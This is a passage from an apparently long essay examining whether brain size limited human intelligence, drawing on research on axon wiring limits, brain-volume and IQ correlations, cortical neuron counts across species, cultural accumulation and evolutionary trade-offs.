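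Large brains deal with the problem by making only some of their axons fast. Wang, Shultz and colleagues (2008), in *Functional Trade-Offs in White Matter Axonal Scaling*, found that as brains get larger, from shrews to whales, white matter shifts from compact, slow, unmyelinated axons towards large, fast, myelinated ones. According to Hofman's summary of their work, the fastest axons cross the cortex in 1 to 5 milliseconds, even in large brains, but take up more room.

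Most axons in the human brain are much slower than that. Liewald, Miller and colleagues (2014), in *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter*, used an electron microscope to measure axons insulated with myelin from three human brains and a macaque's. The human axons ranged from 0.16 to 9 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) in diameter, and in nearly every sample the average was below 1 micrometre. Some fibres in the human brain are about 15 centimetres long, so a signal would have to move at 30 metres a second to travel the length of one in 5 milliseconds. The thickest axons could probably carry signals that fast, since axons 10 micrometres wide in cats carry them at about 50 metres a second. At the same ratio of speed to width, a signal in a 1-micrometre axon would take about 30 milliseconds. In one without myelin, it would take more than 150.

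It is unclear how much these delays matter. Liewald and colleagues point out that large brains work very well even though most of their long axons are slow, and they suggest that a wide range of delays may be useful. A neuron that receives some signals quickly and others late can respond to a pattern spread out over time, which might help to distinguish speech sounds such as "b" and "p". This is speculative, but it is a reason not to assume that every added millisecond of delay makes the brain work worse.

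Processing signals within the cortex also takes time. *Cerebral cortical processing time is elongated in human brain evolution* argues that longer processing is an overlooked drawback of having more cortical neurons, because more of them take part in each task, such as recognising a familiar face.

### Why axons cannot be much thinner

Thinner wiring would have allowed more neurons and connections in a skull of the same size, but thin axons are unreliable.

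An axon carries pulses using ion channels, protein valves in its membrane that let charged particles through. A change in voltage makes a channel more likely to open, but random heat motion can also open it. Stiffer channels would open by accident less often, but opening them would take more energy. In a thick axon, thousands of channels act together, so one opening at random makes no difference. A thin axon has fewer channels, and each has more influence on the voltage, so if the axon is thin enough, a single channel opening by accident can set off a pulse that the neuron didn't send.

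Faisal and Laughlin (2007), in *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons*, used models of rat and squid axons to simulate how reliably thin axons carry pulses. An axon 0.2 micrometres wide produced about one false pulse a second. Below about 0.1 micrometres, false pulses became so frequent that communication broke down. Real pulses seldom failed, but their timing became less precise as they travelled, and over 2 millimetres the information each pulse carried fell from about 3.5 bits to 2.6. Axons wider than 0.5 micrometres were reliable.

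Simon Laughlin gave a higher limit, telling Scientific American that axons become impossibly noisy at 0.15 to 0.2 micrometres. Either limit leaves little room for axons to shrink. The thinnest axons in the cortex are about 0.1 micrometres wide, and the fine branches that connect neighbouring cortical neurons average about 0.3. These branches could in theory be somewhat thinner, but they would be slower and noisier.

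This limit applies to how much wiring fits into a given space. It explains why evolution could not keep improving the brain by miniaturising its wiring, but it doesn't determine how large a brain can be.

### Estimates of the largest useful brain

Hofman's ceiling comes from the different growth rates of grey and white matter. Subtracting both from the volume of the whole brain leaves the volume of everything outside the cortex and its wiring, such as the cerebellum and the brainstem. For a brain of volume V, the calculation is roughly

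remaining volume = V − a × V^0.985 − b × V^1.241

where a and b are constants fitted to living primates. In small brains, the remainder grows as the brain grows. But white matter takes a larger share of each addition, and at 3,575 cubic centimetres the remainder reaches its maximum of 366. At that size, each extra cubic centimetre of brain consists of about 0.4 of grey matter and 0.6 of white, leaving nothing for other structures. Beyond it the other structures would have to shrink, and at about 8,750 cubic centimetres they would disappear. Hofman takes the peak as the point of greatest processing capacity, because a growing cortex would then depend on shrinking structures elsewhere to help integrate its activity.

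In 1984, Prothero and Sundsten made an earlier estimate based on the folding of the cortex. A mouse's brain enlarged to human size without changing shape would have about 480 square centimetres of cortex, but a human brain has about 2,000 because its cortex is folded. Fibres leave each fold through its base, which Prothero and Sundsten called the gyral "window". More folding means narrower folds, and eventually narrower windows. In their model, the total area of the windows is largest in a brain of 2,800 cubic centimetres, and a brain larger than that would have more cortex but less room for the fibres that connect it.

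Cochrane and colleagues considered speed as well as space. They defined intelligence as the ability to compare incoming signals with as many stored memories as possible in the shortest time, and calculated how this ability would vary with the number of connections and the speed of axons. The best brain in their model had about twice the volume of ours, but performance near the optimum hardly changed with size. The human brain performed only 20 to 30 percent below that optimum.

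They also calculated when a brain would overheat. Hofman cites this work for the claim that heat and metabolism alone are unlikely to limit the brain until it is at least ten times its present size. The original figure is for heat alone and refers to diameter, which means about a thousand times the present volume. Blood vessels would become a problem earlier. They fill about a fourteenth of the brain, and in the model their share doubles each time the brain doubles in width. After three doublings they would fill more than half of it, so the researchers put this limit at about 250 times the present volume. The calculation assumes that the heart could supply all the blood required and that the blood would arrive at its normal temperature. But a brain somewhat larger than ours is clearly possible, since *Thermodynamic constraints on neural dimensions, firing rates, brain temperature and size*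 (2009) gives the mass of the largest mammalian brain as 5 kilograms, more than three times that of a human brain.

### How reliable the estimates are

No living primate has a brain larger than a human's, so any estimate for a larger primate brain extrapolates beyond the data. Hofman acknowledges that his model assumes the same design will continue, and that new structures or greater specialisation could change the result.

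Evolution has changed the brain's wiring before. Ventura-Antunes, Mota and Herculano-Houzel (2013), in *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification*, found that white matter grows much faster in rodents than in primates as the cortex gains neurons. With a similar number of cortical neurons, a primate has less white matter than a rodent, and each neuron is less likely to send an axon into it. Primate neurons also stay small as brains grow. Scientific American reports that a rodent would need a 45-kilogram brain to have 100 billion neurons, roughly the number in a 1.4-kilogram human brain. A biologist who knew only rodents would have set the limit far too low. A second change of this kind may not be possible in primates, but a curve fitted to living primates can't rule it out.

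The estimates are also less precise than they look. Hofman's ceiling depends on a small remainder, about a tenth of the brain at its peak, left after subtracting two much larger volumes. Small errors in the exponents could therefore move the peak by hundreds of cubic centimetres. Cochrane and colleagues used rough inputs, including a brain about 10 centimetres across. A sphere that wide holds about 520 cubic centimetres, less than half the volume of a human brain. They argue that such errors hardly affect their conclusions because performance changes so little near the optimum, but this also means their model can't locate the best size precisely.

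A more basic problem is that none of these models measures intelligence. Hofman uses the volume of tissue outside the cortex as a proxy, Prothero and Sundsten use the space available for fibres, and Cochrane and colleagues use the speed of memory comparisons. Each could affect thinking, but a brain past the peak on one of them might still solve harder problems, perhaps more slowly.

Some evidence links intelligence to the brain's connections. Scientific American describes a 2009 study by the neuroscientist Martijn van den Heuvel, in which people with shorter paths between brain areas tended to have higher IQs. Another study that year, of 29 people, linked more direct and faster communication to better working memory, the ability to hold several items in mind at once. These are correlations within the normal human range, so they can't show at what brain size the loss of connections would outweigh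 the benefit of more neurons.

The capacity of the brain's wiring may not be what limits thought. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that the senses take in about a billion bits of information a second, while human behaviour as a whole runs at about 10 bits a second. This gap makes it harder to infer a limit on thinking from how much information axons can carry. It doesn't show that the brain has spare capacity, though, because reducing a billion bits to ten may itself take a lot of processing.

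### How close the human brain is to its limits

Hofman writes that humans have nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence, although he puts the maximum brain size at more than twice ours. *The Limits of Intelligence*, in Scientific American, argues similarly that most ways of improving the brain would soon meet physical obstacles. Larger brains need more wiring, faster axons need more space and energy, and thinner axons misfire. The neurobiologist Gerhard Roth adds that bees, octopuses, crows and mammals use much the same basic circuits for tasks such as vision and navigation. If different lineages arrived at the same design, there may be little left to improve.

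Later research supports parts of this case, finding that larger primate brains have sparser long-distance connections and that most of their long axons are slow. But researchers have no primate brain of 2,000 or 3,000 cubic centimetres to study, so the ceilings remain untested. Neanderthal braincases were up to 20 percent larger than ours, according to Cochrane and colleagues, which is slight evidence against a limit at exactly our size.

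Distinguishing brain size from performance makes the two positions easier to reconcile. In Cochrane and colleagues' model, the brain could double in volume before reaching its best size, but the improvement would be modest. They concluded that humans are within 10 to 20 percent of the maximum, though earlier in the same article they put the gap at 20 to 30 percent. Laughlin also doubts that there is a hard limit. He expects each addition to the brain to bring less benefit than the one before.

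If wiring sets a limit on brain size, the human brain stopped well short of it, so wiring alone can't explain why growth ended at about 1,350 cubic centimetres. Wiring may still have contributed by making extra brain tissue less useful. A larger brain would not have been worth the extra food if it worked only slightly better.

Diminishing returns would also weaken premise 2. If doubling the brain's size would have improved it by only 20 or 30 percent, then size limited human intelligence only slightly, and a wider birth canal would not have produced people far more intelligent than us. But that estimate applies only to brains built from neurons like ours, and a machine with faster signals could have a much larger optimum size.

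## How far brain size accounts for cognitive ability

Premise 2 is that brain size was the main limit on human intelligence. Researchers can test this by comparing people with one another and humans with other animals. Among people, brain size correlates only modestly with intelligence test scores. The relationship looks stronger across species, but only if researchers count the neurons in the cortex instead of weighing the brain.

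### Brain volume and IQ

IQ tests are scaled to have an average score of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) combined studies that compared IQ with brain volume measured by scans, covering 194 samples and 26,764 people. In healthy people the correlation was 0.24, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

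Early studies found much stronger correlations between brain size and intelligence than later ones did. The first to use magnetic resonance imaging, in 1991, reported a correlation of 0.51 in 20 men. The figure fell as studies became larger, and published correlations tended to be higher than unpublished ones, which suggests that researchers were more likely to report strong results. To see how much the correlation depended on method, Pietschnig and colleagues calculated it in 432 ways, varying which people and tests they included and how they combined the results. The estimates ran from 0.10 to 0.37, and three quarters were no higher than 0.26. Correlations were higher for thorough tests, which best measure g (a single number that summarises what different mental tests share).

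A large single study gave a similar result. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* (Cox, Ritchie and colleagues, 2019) used data from 18,426 people aged 44 to 81, who each had a brain scan and took up to four short mental tests. It found a correlation of 0.276 between brain volume and g after adjusting for age and sex.

Variance measures how widely values are spread, and squaring a correlation gives the share of one quantity's variance that the other can predict. Brain volume therefore predicts about 6 percent of the variance in IQ if the correlation is 0.24, and 7.6 percent if it is 0.276. At 0.24, people whose brains are one standard deviation larger than average have an average IQ of 103.6, but their scores still have a standard deviation of 14.6, close to the whole population's 15. If you picked two people at random, the one with the larger brain would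 have the higher IQ about 58 percent of the time.

So brain size is not the main reason some people are more able than others. Premise 2 could still be true, because a limit that everyone shares does not show up in the differences between people. At sea level, the amount of oxygen in the air does not explain why some runners are faster than others, yet all of them would slow down at high altitude.

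### Whether larger brains cause higher scores

Brain size and IQ might be correlated even if brain size has no effect on IQ. Children from richer families, for instance, might grow larger brains because they eat better, and score higher on IQ tests because they go to better schools. Comparing siblings rules out many such explanations, because siblings usually share a home and parents.

Lee, McGue and colleagues (2019), in *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence*, compared siblings in a sample of 1,022 people. The sibling with the larger brain tended to have the higher intelligence score, with a correlation of 0.18 after adjusting for measurement error. In a second sample of 2,698 people, the correlation between head circumference and intelligence within families was 0.19. Earlier studies had found no such tendency, but each had fewer than 100 participants, too few to reliably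 detect a relationship this weak.

Siblings can still differ in ways that affect both brain size and test scores, such as a serious childhood illness. Lee and Morris (2025), in *Three Promising Directions in the Study of Intelligence With Genetic Methods*, explain how genetic data can help. If a larger brain raises intelligence, genetic variants that enlarge the brain should also raise intelligence. Variants that raise intelligence need not enlarge the brain, since they could act in another way, such as by changing how synapses adjust during learning.

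Data that Jansen and colleagues published in 2020 fit this pattern. All 24 genetic variants most strongly linked to brain volume shifted IQ in the same direction. Of the 243 variants most strongly linked to IQ, only 151, or 62 percent, shifted brain volume in the same direction, when chance alone would give about half. *Mendelian randomization suggests that head circumference, but not birth weight and length* reports that variants for a larger head in infancy go with higher intelligence. It reports no evidence of an effect for birth weight or length, so general growth is unlikely to explain the link.

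Lee and Morris conclude that the link between brain volume and intelligence is probably causal. They also report that the pattern weakens in larger studies, which identify more variants. They favor the explanation that volume is a proxy for something else, possibly the number of neurons in certain important regions.

The difference between the sexes also suggests that volume itself is not what counts. According to research that Cox and colleagues cite, men's brains are larger than women's by about 1.41 standard deviations on average, but the sexes differ little or not at all in average intelligence. At a correlation of 0.24 between volume and intelligence, a gap that large would correspond to about 5 IQ points. Yet volume predicts scores about equally well among women and among men. Deary, Cox and Hill (2021), in *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, think other features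 of the brain's structure and connections probably compensate for the difference in size. They also cite a study of 73-year-olds in which several brain measures together, including cortical thickness and the condition of the white matter, accounted for up to 18 percent of the variance in general intelligence.

### What the correlation implies for a doubled brain

The correlation allows a crude estimate of what a larger brain would add. In the Biobank sample, the average brain volume was 1,168 cubic centimetres and the standard deviation was 111, nearly a tenth of the average. (The average is below the usual 1,350 partly because the measure leaves out the fluid around the brain.) Doubling an average brain would therefore add about ten standard deviations of volume. If each of them brings 0.24 standard deviations of IQ, the gain is

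10 × 0.24 × 15 = 36 IQ points

An IQ of 136 would put a person in the top 1 percent of today's population, but the 36-point gain depends heavily on the inputs. The lowest and highest correlations estimated by Pietschnig and colleagues would give gains of 15 and 56 points, and the within-family correlation of 0.18 would give 27. Brain volumes vary less within one sex, with a standard deviation of about 8 percent of the average, so doubling brain volume adds more standard deviations and the gain rises from 36 points to about 46.

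The same correlation can make brain size seem trivial or important. Brain size predicts only 6 percent of the variance in cognitive ability, partly because people's brains differ so little in size. Doubling brain size would be a far larger change than the difference between almost any two healthy adults, so even a weak relationship implies a large difference in ability.

But this calculation may be unreliable, because nobody in the sample had a brain close to twice the average size, and a trend that holds over a few standard deviations may not continue to ten. The drawbacks of longer wiring would probably flatten it. Even within the normal range, men have considerably larger brains than women on average but do not score higher.

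The estimate could also be much too low. If cognitive ability depends on the number of neurons, then brain volume is an imprecise measure of the cause, which makes the relationship look weaker than it is. *The uniqueness of the human brain* reports three studies in which the number of neurons in the cortex varied between individuals by 100 percent or more, far more than brain volume does. And if human brains had doubled in size through evolution, natural selection could also have adjusted their wiring. Existing differences between people can't show the effect of such adjustments.

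Applying the formula to other animals gives absurd results. A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of ours, or about 6.7 standard deviations below the human average, so the formula subtracts 24 points and gives it an IQ of 76. People with an IQ of 76 can hold a conversation, but no chimpanzee has learned to. An elephant's brain is about three times the size of ours, which would give it an IQ of 172.

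### Measures of brain size across species

Elephants are a problem for any theory that ranks animals' cognitive ability by brain weight. An adult elephant's brain weighs about 5 kilograms, according to *Aging*, a review of elephant biology, and some whales have larger brains. Elephants have excellent long-term memories, but *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals* describes them as less able than chimpanzees at using tools and recognising themselves in a mirror.

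Biologists therefore often compare the brain with the body. The simple ratio of the two doesn't work, since the animal with the largest brain for its weight is a shrew, as the psychiatrist Scott Alexander points out in Slate Star Codex's *Neurons And Intelligence*. A better measure is the encephalization quotient, which divides an animal's brain weight by the weight expected for its body. One common formula is

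expected brain weight = constant × (body weight)^0.66

so an animal twice as heavy should have a brain about 58 percent heavier. An elephant's quotient is about 2, meaning that its brain is twice as heavy as expected. This measure usually agrees with people's impressions of which animals are clever, but it has some clear failures. Capuchin monkeys have a higher quotient than chimpanzees, and some birds have a lower one than small mammals that seem much less intelligent. It's also hard to see why a large body should need so much brain to run it. An elephant has as many legs as a mouse.

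The number of neurons in the cortex accounts for cognitive ability better than brain size does. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, found 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, three times as many as in a human brain. But 97.5 percent of them were in the cerebellum. The elephant's cortex has twice the volume of ours but only 5.6 billion neurons, about a third of the human number.

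A large cortex can have so few neurons because, in most mammals other than primates, species with more neurons also have much bigger ones. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* (Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas, 2014) compared 41 species and found that a cortex with ten times as many neurons as another weighs about 12 times as much in primates and about 49 times as much in other mammals.

The human cortex has 16 billion neurons and weighs 1,233 grams, which fits the rule for primates. By this measure, the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, with neurons packed no more densely than expected for a primate brain of its size. This somewhat supports premise 2, because if people differ from other primates mainly in how many neurons they have, that difference is a natural explanation for their greater ability.

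However, cell counts do not show how the cells connect, so Yudkowsky could still be right that better algorithms made most of the difference. Some parts of the human brain have also grown more than others. The prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, makes up nearly 30 percent of the neocortex (the main part of the cortex) in humans and 17 percent in chimpanzees, according to *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*.

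### Crows and whales

Crows have tiny brains but make and use tools. Bird brains can have up to 200,000 neurons per milligram, several times the human density, so a small crow can have as many neurons as a fairly large monkey. Alexander describes a survey by AI Impacts, a research group, in which people rated the intelligence of animal behaviours without knowing which species they came from. They rated birds about as highly as primates with similar numbers of neurons. The ratings are only opinions, but they suggest that the number of neurons matters more than brain volume. They also suggest that intelligence doesn't require the layered structure of the mammalian cortex, because the corresponding part of a bird's brain groups its neurons into clusters instead.

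Whales and dolphins may not fit the idea that cognitive ability depends on the number of neurons in the cortex. Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, estimated that the long-finned pilot whale, a large dolphin, has over 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than any other mammal studied by then, including humans. But a formula based on hoofed animals, the closest living relatives of whales, predicts only about 3 billion for a cortex of that size.

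| Animal | Neurons in the cortex | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Long-finned pilot whale | over 37 billion | disputed; about 3 billion predicted |
| Human | 16 billion | averages in three studies range from 10.2 to 21 billion |
| Harbour porpoise | 15 billion | disputed |
| Minke whale | 13 billion | disputed |
| Gorilla and orangutan | about 8 billion | |
| African elephant | 5.6 billion | |
| Smoky shrew | 0.01 billion | |

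Mortensen and colleagues counted cells in tissue samples under a microscope, while Herculano-Houzel's group dissolves the tissue and counts the cell nuclei left behind. Her group says the two methods normally give similar results. If so, the choice of method can't explain a twelvefold gap. Human counts are also uncertain, though by much less. Goriely (2024) argues in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that the whole human brain could have anywhere from 61 to 99 billion neurons.

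*Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* acknowledges that the high estimates, if true, would contradict the hypothesis that the number of cortical neurons is the most direct predictor of cognitive ability. One way to save the hypothesis is to include other properties of the brain. In a review that Alexander quotes, Ursula Dicke and Gerhard Roth conclude that intelligence in mammals best matches a combination of the number of cortical neurons, how densely they are packed, the distance between them and how fast their axons carry signals. Whales and elephants do poorly on the last three. The theory is plausible because long, slow connections delay signals, but a theory with four variables can fit exceptional species much more easily than a theory with one. It is also hard to check, because nobody has an intelligence test that works equally well for whales and apes.

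If the combined measure is right, premise 2 needs revising. Intelligence would be limited by the number of neurons that can communicate quickly, and a brain could grow much larger without overcoming that limit.

### Language and accumulated culture

Another account attributes most of the gap between humans and chimpanzees to what people learn from one another. Its best-known defenders include the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and the psychologist Michael Muthukrishna. People copy techniques, keep the ones that work and occasionally improve them. Over many generations this can produce tools and methods that no single person could have invented. Henrich and Muthukrishna call a connected population a "collective brain", and argue that how much it invents depends heavily on how many members it has and how well they can learn from each other.

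One of Henrich's examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who died in the Australian interior in 1861. They had been living largely on nardoo, a fern that local Aboriginal people knew how to prepare safely. The explorers had brains no smaller than anyone else's, but they lacked knowledge that the local people had built up over a very long time. Henrich also argues that the people of Tasmania lost some of their ancestors' tools after rising seas cut the island off, because too few people remained to maintain complex skills. Other anthropologists dispute that explanation.

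Experiments with young children support the account more directly. In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on physical tasks, which involved space, quantities and causes, and much better on social tasks such as learning a solution by watching someone else. A child of that age already has a brain more than twice the size of a chimpanzee's. If size brought a large general advantage, the children should have done better on the physical tasks too. But a toddler's brain is still far from mature, and adults would have done much better on all the tasks.

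Human brains reached their modern size long before the first farms, and the technology of the past few centuries came without any comparable growth in brain size. Both facts also favour culture as an explanation of human power. Pilot whales would fit this account even if they do have 37 billion cortical neurons, because an animal without hands or a language like ours might be unable to accumulate technology however clever it was.

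But culture can't be the whole explanation. Chimpanzees raised in human homes had access to much of the same culture as a child, and a few learned dozens of signs or more, but none acquired language as children do. Something in the human brain makes it possible to take part in culture, and having more neurons may be part of it. Dicke and Roth combine the two explanations, crediting the brain's capacity to process information first and calling language an "additional intelligence amplifier".

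### Predictions for a larger brain

Suppose a child has 32 billion cortical neurons, twice the usual number, and grows up in an ordinary family. If neuron count is the main source of ability, she should be able to solve problems that nobody else can, including problems she was never taught how to solve. Humans have about twice as many cortical neurons as gorillas, so her advantage over other people might be as large as ours over gorillas. It would be smaller if the extra neurons were farther apart and slower to communicate. The correlation between brain size and IQ also suggests a smaller gain, which would make her exceptionally bright but no brighter than many people alive today.

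On the cultural account, she would probably learn faster than her classmates and might invent more as an adult, but she would still depend on other people for nearly everything she knew. Stranded in the Australian interior, she might not do much better than Burke and Wills. A population of such people could do far better. If each learned a little faster and forgot a little less, knowledge would build up more quickly with every generation, and the difference could eventually become enormous.

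A larger brain can help on both accounts, but they differ on how much of the gap between chimpanzees and humans came from the growth of individual brains, and therefore on how much further growth would help. If the neuron account is right, the gap is a reasonable estimate of the benefit of roughly tripling a primate's brain, but if culture produced most of the gap, tripling the brain again might not produce another as large.

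## Whether natural selection was pushing for more intelligence

The brain-size argument usually assumes that selection kept favouring greater intelligence until anatomy stopped brains from getting bigger. Alternatively, the reproductive benefits of extra intelligence may have stopped outweighing its drawbacks. A bigger brain could have made people more intelligent and still not have evolved if the people who had one raised fewer children than their neighbours.

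### Hard limits and balances of cost

A trait has reached a hard limit when no viable variant exceeds that limit. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, give the example of a titanium skeleton, which no animal could evolve because living cells cannot join tiny metal crystals into solid metal. When a trade-off holds a trait in place, variants beyond the usual size exist, but their carriers leave fewer descendants.

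Suppose that 100 extra cubic centimetres of brain would raise the number of surviving children by 5 percent, the next 100 by 3 percent and the next by 1 percent, while the food and time needed to grow each addition would lower it by 2 percent. Selection would favour the first two additions but not the third, even though the third would also make people more intelligent. In cliff-edge selection at birth, a head that doesn't fit is a hard limit for one baby, but the average size of newborns' heads reflects a balance between the advantages of a larger head and the risk that it won't fit.

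Healthy people with brains 20 percent larger than average are not especially rare, so the present average is not a hard limit. The fossil record also suggests that brain size reflects a balance between the advantages and disadvantages of a larger brain. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, found that our ancestors' brains stayed about the same size from 3.2 to 2 million years ago, grew for half a million years, stopped growing for 800,000 years and then grew again until about 10,000 years ago. A long pause therefore doesn't show that a brain has reached its maximum size. The disadvantages may have shrunk when the second pause ended, or the advantages may have grown, although a mutation that removed a hard limit would leave similar fossils.

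Brains can also shrink as species evolve. *Reconstructing the ups and downs of primate brain evolution* (Montgomery, Capellini and colleagues, 2010) compared 37 living and 23 extinct primate species. Brains generally grew over time, but they became smaller along several branches of the family tree, as one would expect wherever a large brain's benefits no longer outweighed its drawbacks.

### Bostrom and Sandberg's test

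Bostrom and his Oxford colleague Anders Sandberg devised a test for proposals to enhance the human body. They ask why, if a change would be an improvement, people have not already evolved it. If there is no good answer, the change probably has a hidden drawback. They describe three kinds of answer and use brain size as an example.

One is that circumstances have changed. Food is ample, caesareans are available, and Bostrom and Sandberg point out that a longer childhood is much less dangerous than it was for hunter-gatherers. They therefore think a treatment that moderately increased brain growth before birth, or slightly prolonged it in infancy, would pass the test, because it would have been harmful in the past but might be beneficial now. Modern life also rewards abilities our ancestors hardly used, such as reading and advanced arithmetic.

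Another answer is that people value things that don't increase the number of their descendants, as their use of contraception shows most clearly. If children with larger brains took longer to raise, parents might have fewer of them and still think it worthwhile. Anyone who gives this answer should be able to say how larger brains would reduce reproduction, because an unidentified drawback might turn out to be a serious illness.

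Finally, evolution may have been unable to make the change. Brains could hardly have evolved silicon chips to help them calculate. A species can also get stuck when every small change would do harm, even though a large one would help. Losing the appendix would probably prevent many dangerous infections, but a slightly smaller appendix is more likely to become infected. A better layout for the brain's wiring might be unreachable for the same reason, if it required many changes at once.

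Some improvements may not have had time to spread. Bostrom and Sandberg calculate that a mutation that raises reproductive success by 0.1 percent takes about 230,000 years to go from 0.01 percent of the population to half of it. With an advantage of 10 percent, it takes 2,300 years. People have had brains of modern size for well over 100,000 years, so a lack of time could explain why a slightly useful mutation hasn't spread, but not why a very useful one that appeared early hasn't.

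All three answers leave room for improvement, so the brain-size argument doesn't need a hard limit. Even if larger brains would have left humans with fewer descendants, that tradeoff doesn't apply to a company building a larger computer. But this reasoning covers only burdens unrelated to thinking itself, such as the need for more food and childcare. If improving one mental ability makes another worse, machines might face the same problem.

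### Trade-offs within thinking

More of a mental ability isn't always better. Imagine someone picking berries who needs five minutes to walk from one bush to the next. After t minutes at a bush she has picked a share of its fruit equal to 1 − e^(−0.6t), so she picks quickly at first and then more slowly. Her average yield, in bushes per minute, is

yield = (1 − e^(−0.6t)) / (t + 5)

The fruit picker does best to leave after about 2.9 minutes, when she has picked 83 percent of the fruit. If she stays for ten minutes, her yield falls by 36 percent. People face a similar choice when they decide whether to continue a line of thought or try another, so a person who can concentrate for longer may sometimes do worse.

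Studies of stimulants are consistent with this. Randall, Shneerson and File found in 2005 that modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, improved performance only among volunteers with lower IQs. In 2009, Farah and colleagues found that amphetamine helped people who did badly on a word-association puzzle and hindered those who did well. Part of this pattern may be statistical, since people who score unusually low once tend to do better the next time without any drug.

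Memory may also have a best level. In 1968 the Russian psychologist Alexander Luria described a man named Shereshevskii, whose memory seemed to have no limits but who was bad at remembering faces. Most people recognise a face by a few stable features, but Shereshevskii noticed every shift of expression, so the face seemed to him to keep changing. A mind that keeps every detail may find it harder to generalise. But one unusual man is weak evidence, and the mathematician John von Neumann, one of the finest abstract thinkers of his century, is a counterexample. *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (Hsu, 2014) quotes a colleague who heard him recite the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities* for ten or fifteen minutes.

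Abilities may also compete for brain tissue. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), an update of the earlier chapter, suggests that a greater talent for abstract symbols might leave less cortex for smell, navigation or detecting movement. If performance on each of two tasks rose with the square root of the cortex devoted to it, changing an even split to 70 and 30 percent would improve one task by 18 percent and worsen the other by 23 percent. Doubling the whole cortex while keeping the split even would improve both by 41 percent.

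Competition for tissue therefore limits only a brain of fixed size, so a larger brain or computer could escape it. A larger brain would not remove the berry picker's problem, though a better one could judge more accurately when to leave. Trade-offs also don't seem to explain most of the differences between people, since those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others.

### Unused genetic variation

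Hsu, a physicist, argues that the genetic variants already present in the human population could produce someone far more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived. He estimates that about 10,000 variants affect test scores, each by a tiny amount, and that the rarer version usually lowers the score. If their effects are equal and add up, one standard deviation of ability corresponds to roughly 100 variants, the square root of 10,000. Von Neumann, whom Hsu places six standard deviations above average, would have had about 600 more favourable variants than the average person. Someone with nearly all of them would be about 100 standard deviations above average, but such a person would almost never be born by chance.

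This arithmetic is rough. In a more detailed example, Hsu gives the average person 1,000 unfavourable variants and someone three standard deviations above average 900. Removing all 1,000 would then add about 30 standard deviations rather than 100. That is still 450 IQ points, although the IQ scale has no clear meaning that far from the average. The number of variants is also uncertain, because the noise in Hsu's data was somewhat larger than the signal he was looking for.

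He supports the extrapolation with results from breeding. After more than 100 generations of selection on maize, the difference in oil content between the high-oil and low-oil strains was about 32 times the original standard deviation. Farm chickens lay almost one egg a day, compared with about one a month for wild chickens. These cases show that small genetic effects can add up well beyond the natural range. But breeders selected the two maize strains in opposite directions, so neither strain moved 32 standard deviations from its starting point. A hen also takes about a day to form an egg, so egg laying could not increase another thirtyfold.

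Small effects on intelligence might stop adding up much sooner. Hsu himself explains that they seem to add up among people alive today because rare variants seldom occur together. If 10 percent of people carry one variant and 10 percent carry another, only about 1 percent carry both. Studies therefore mostly measure what each variant does on its own, and variants could interact strongly without much effect on the results. Even a person three standard deviations above average differs from the average by only about 100 variants, so those interactions might matter a great deal in someone with 1,000 altered variants.

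The variants are evidence against a hard limit at today's average, since many people carry versions that raise their scores. They also offer some evidence that selection once favoured intelligence. Variants that lower scores tend to be rare, as expected if selection had been removing them while new mutations kept appearing. They could also be rare because they harm health in other ways.

### Whether brains have shrunk since the Ice Age

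If strong selection had been holding human brains at a fixed maximum size, they should have stayed at that size. In 2021, DeSilva and colleagues reported that human brains began shrinking about 3,000 years ago. They suggested that people in complex societies could rely on knowledge held by others, so each person could manage with a smaller brain. They compared humans to ants, whose brains have shrunk in some species with complex colonies.

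Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction*, objected that the data could not support this conclusion. The sample covered almost ten million years, but 578 of its 987 skulls came from the last 100 years. Only 23 dated from between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago, and they came from places as far apart as England, Mali and China, where farming began at different times. When Villmoare and Grabowski averaged the modern human skulls from each century and repeated the analysis, they found no change in brain size over the past 300,000 years.

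DeSilva's team replied in *Human brains have shrunk* (2023) that averaging by century gives a single odd skull as much weight as hundreds of others. They replaced some disputed skulls, added new ones and compared Ice Age people directly with later ones. The 136 Ice Age skulls had an average capacity of 1,458 cubic centimetres, while estimates for people today are mostly between 1,300 and 1,350, or 7 to 11 percent less. The team also listed 19 earlier studies that found an average decrease of 8.5 percent. Smaller bodies may explain part of the decrease, but *Shrunken Social Brains?* describes it as greater than the change in body size would predict.

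Brains probably have shrunk somewhat, though the date of 3,000 years ago rests on very few skulls. Both sides agree that brain size showed no clear trend among modern humans during the Ice Age. The cause of the shrinkage is unknown. Villmoare told Advanced Science News that he saw no reason for selection to reduce brain size, because human survival depends so much on solving complex problems. Today's correlation between brain volume and IQ would imply that the shrinkage lowered IQ by only 3 to 5 points, which better wiring could have offset.

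Miles makes a much stronger claim about culture in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*. He argues that once language allowed people to live in large groups, natural selection could no longer act on intelligence, so no species anywhere can evolve to be cleverer than we are. But people in large societies still differ in their genes and in how many children they raise, so selection can continue even if culture changes which traits it favours.

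### Brain growth as a by-product

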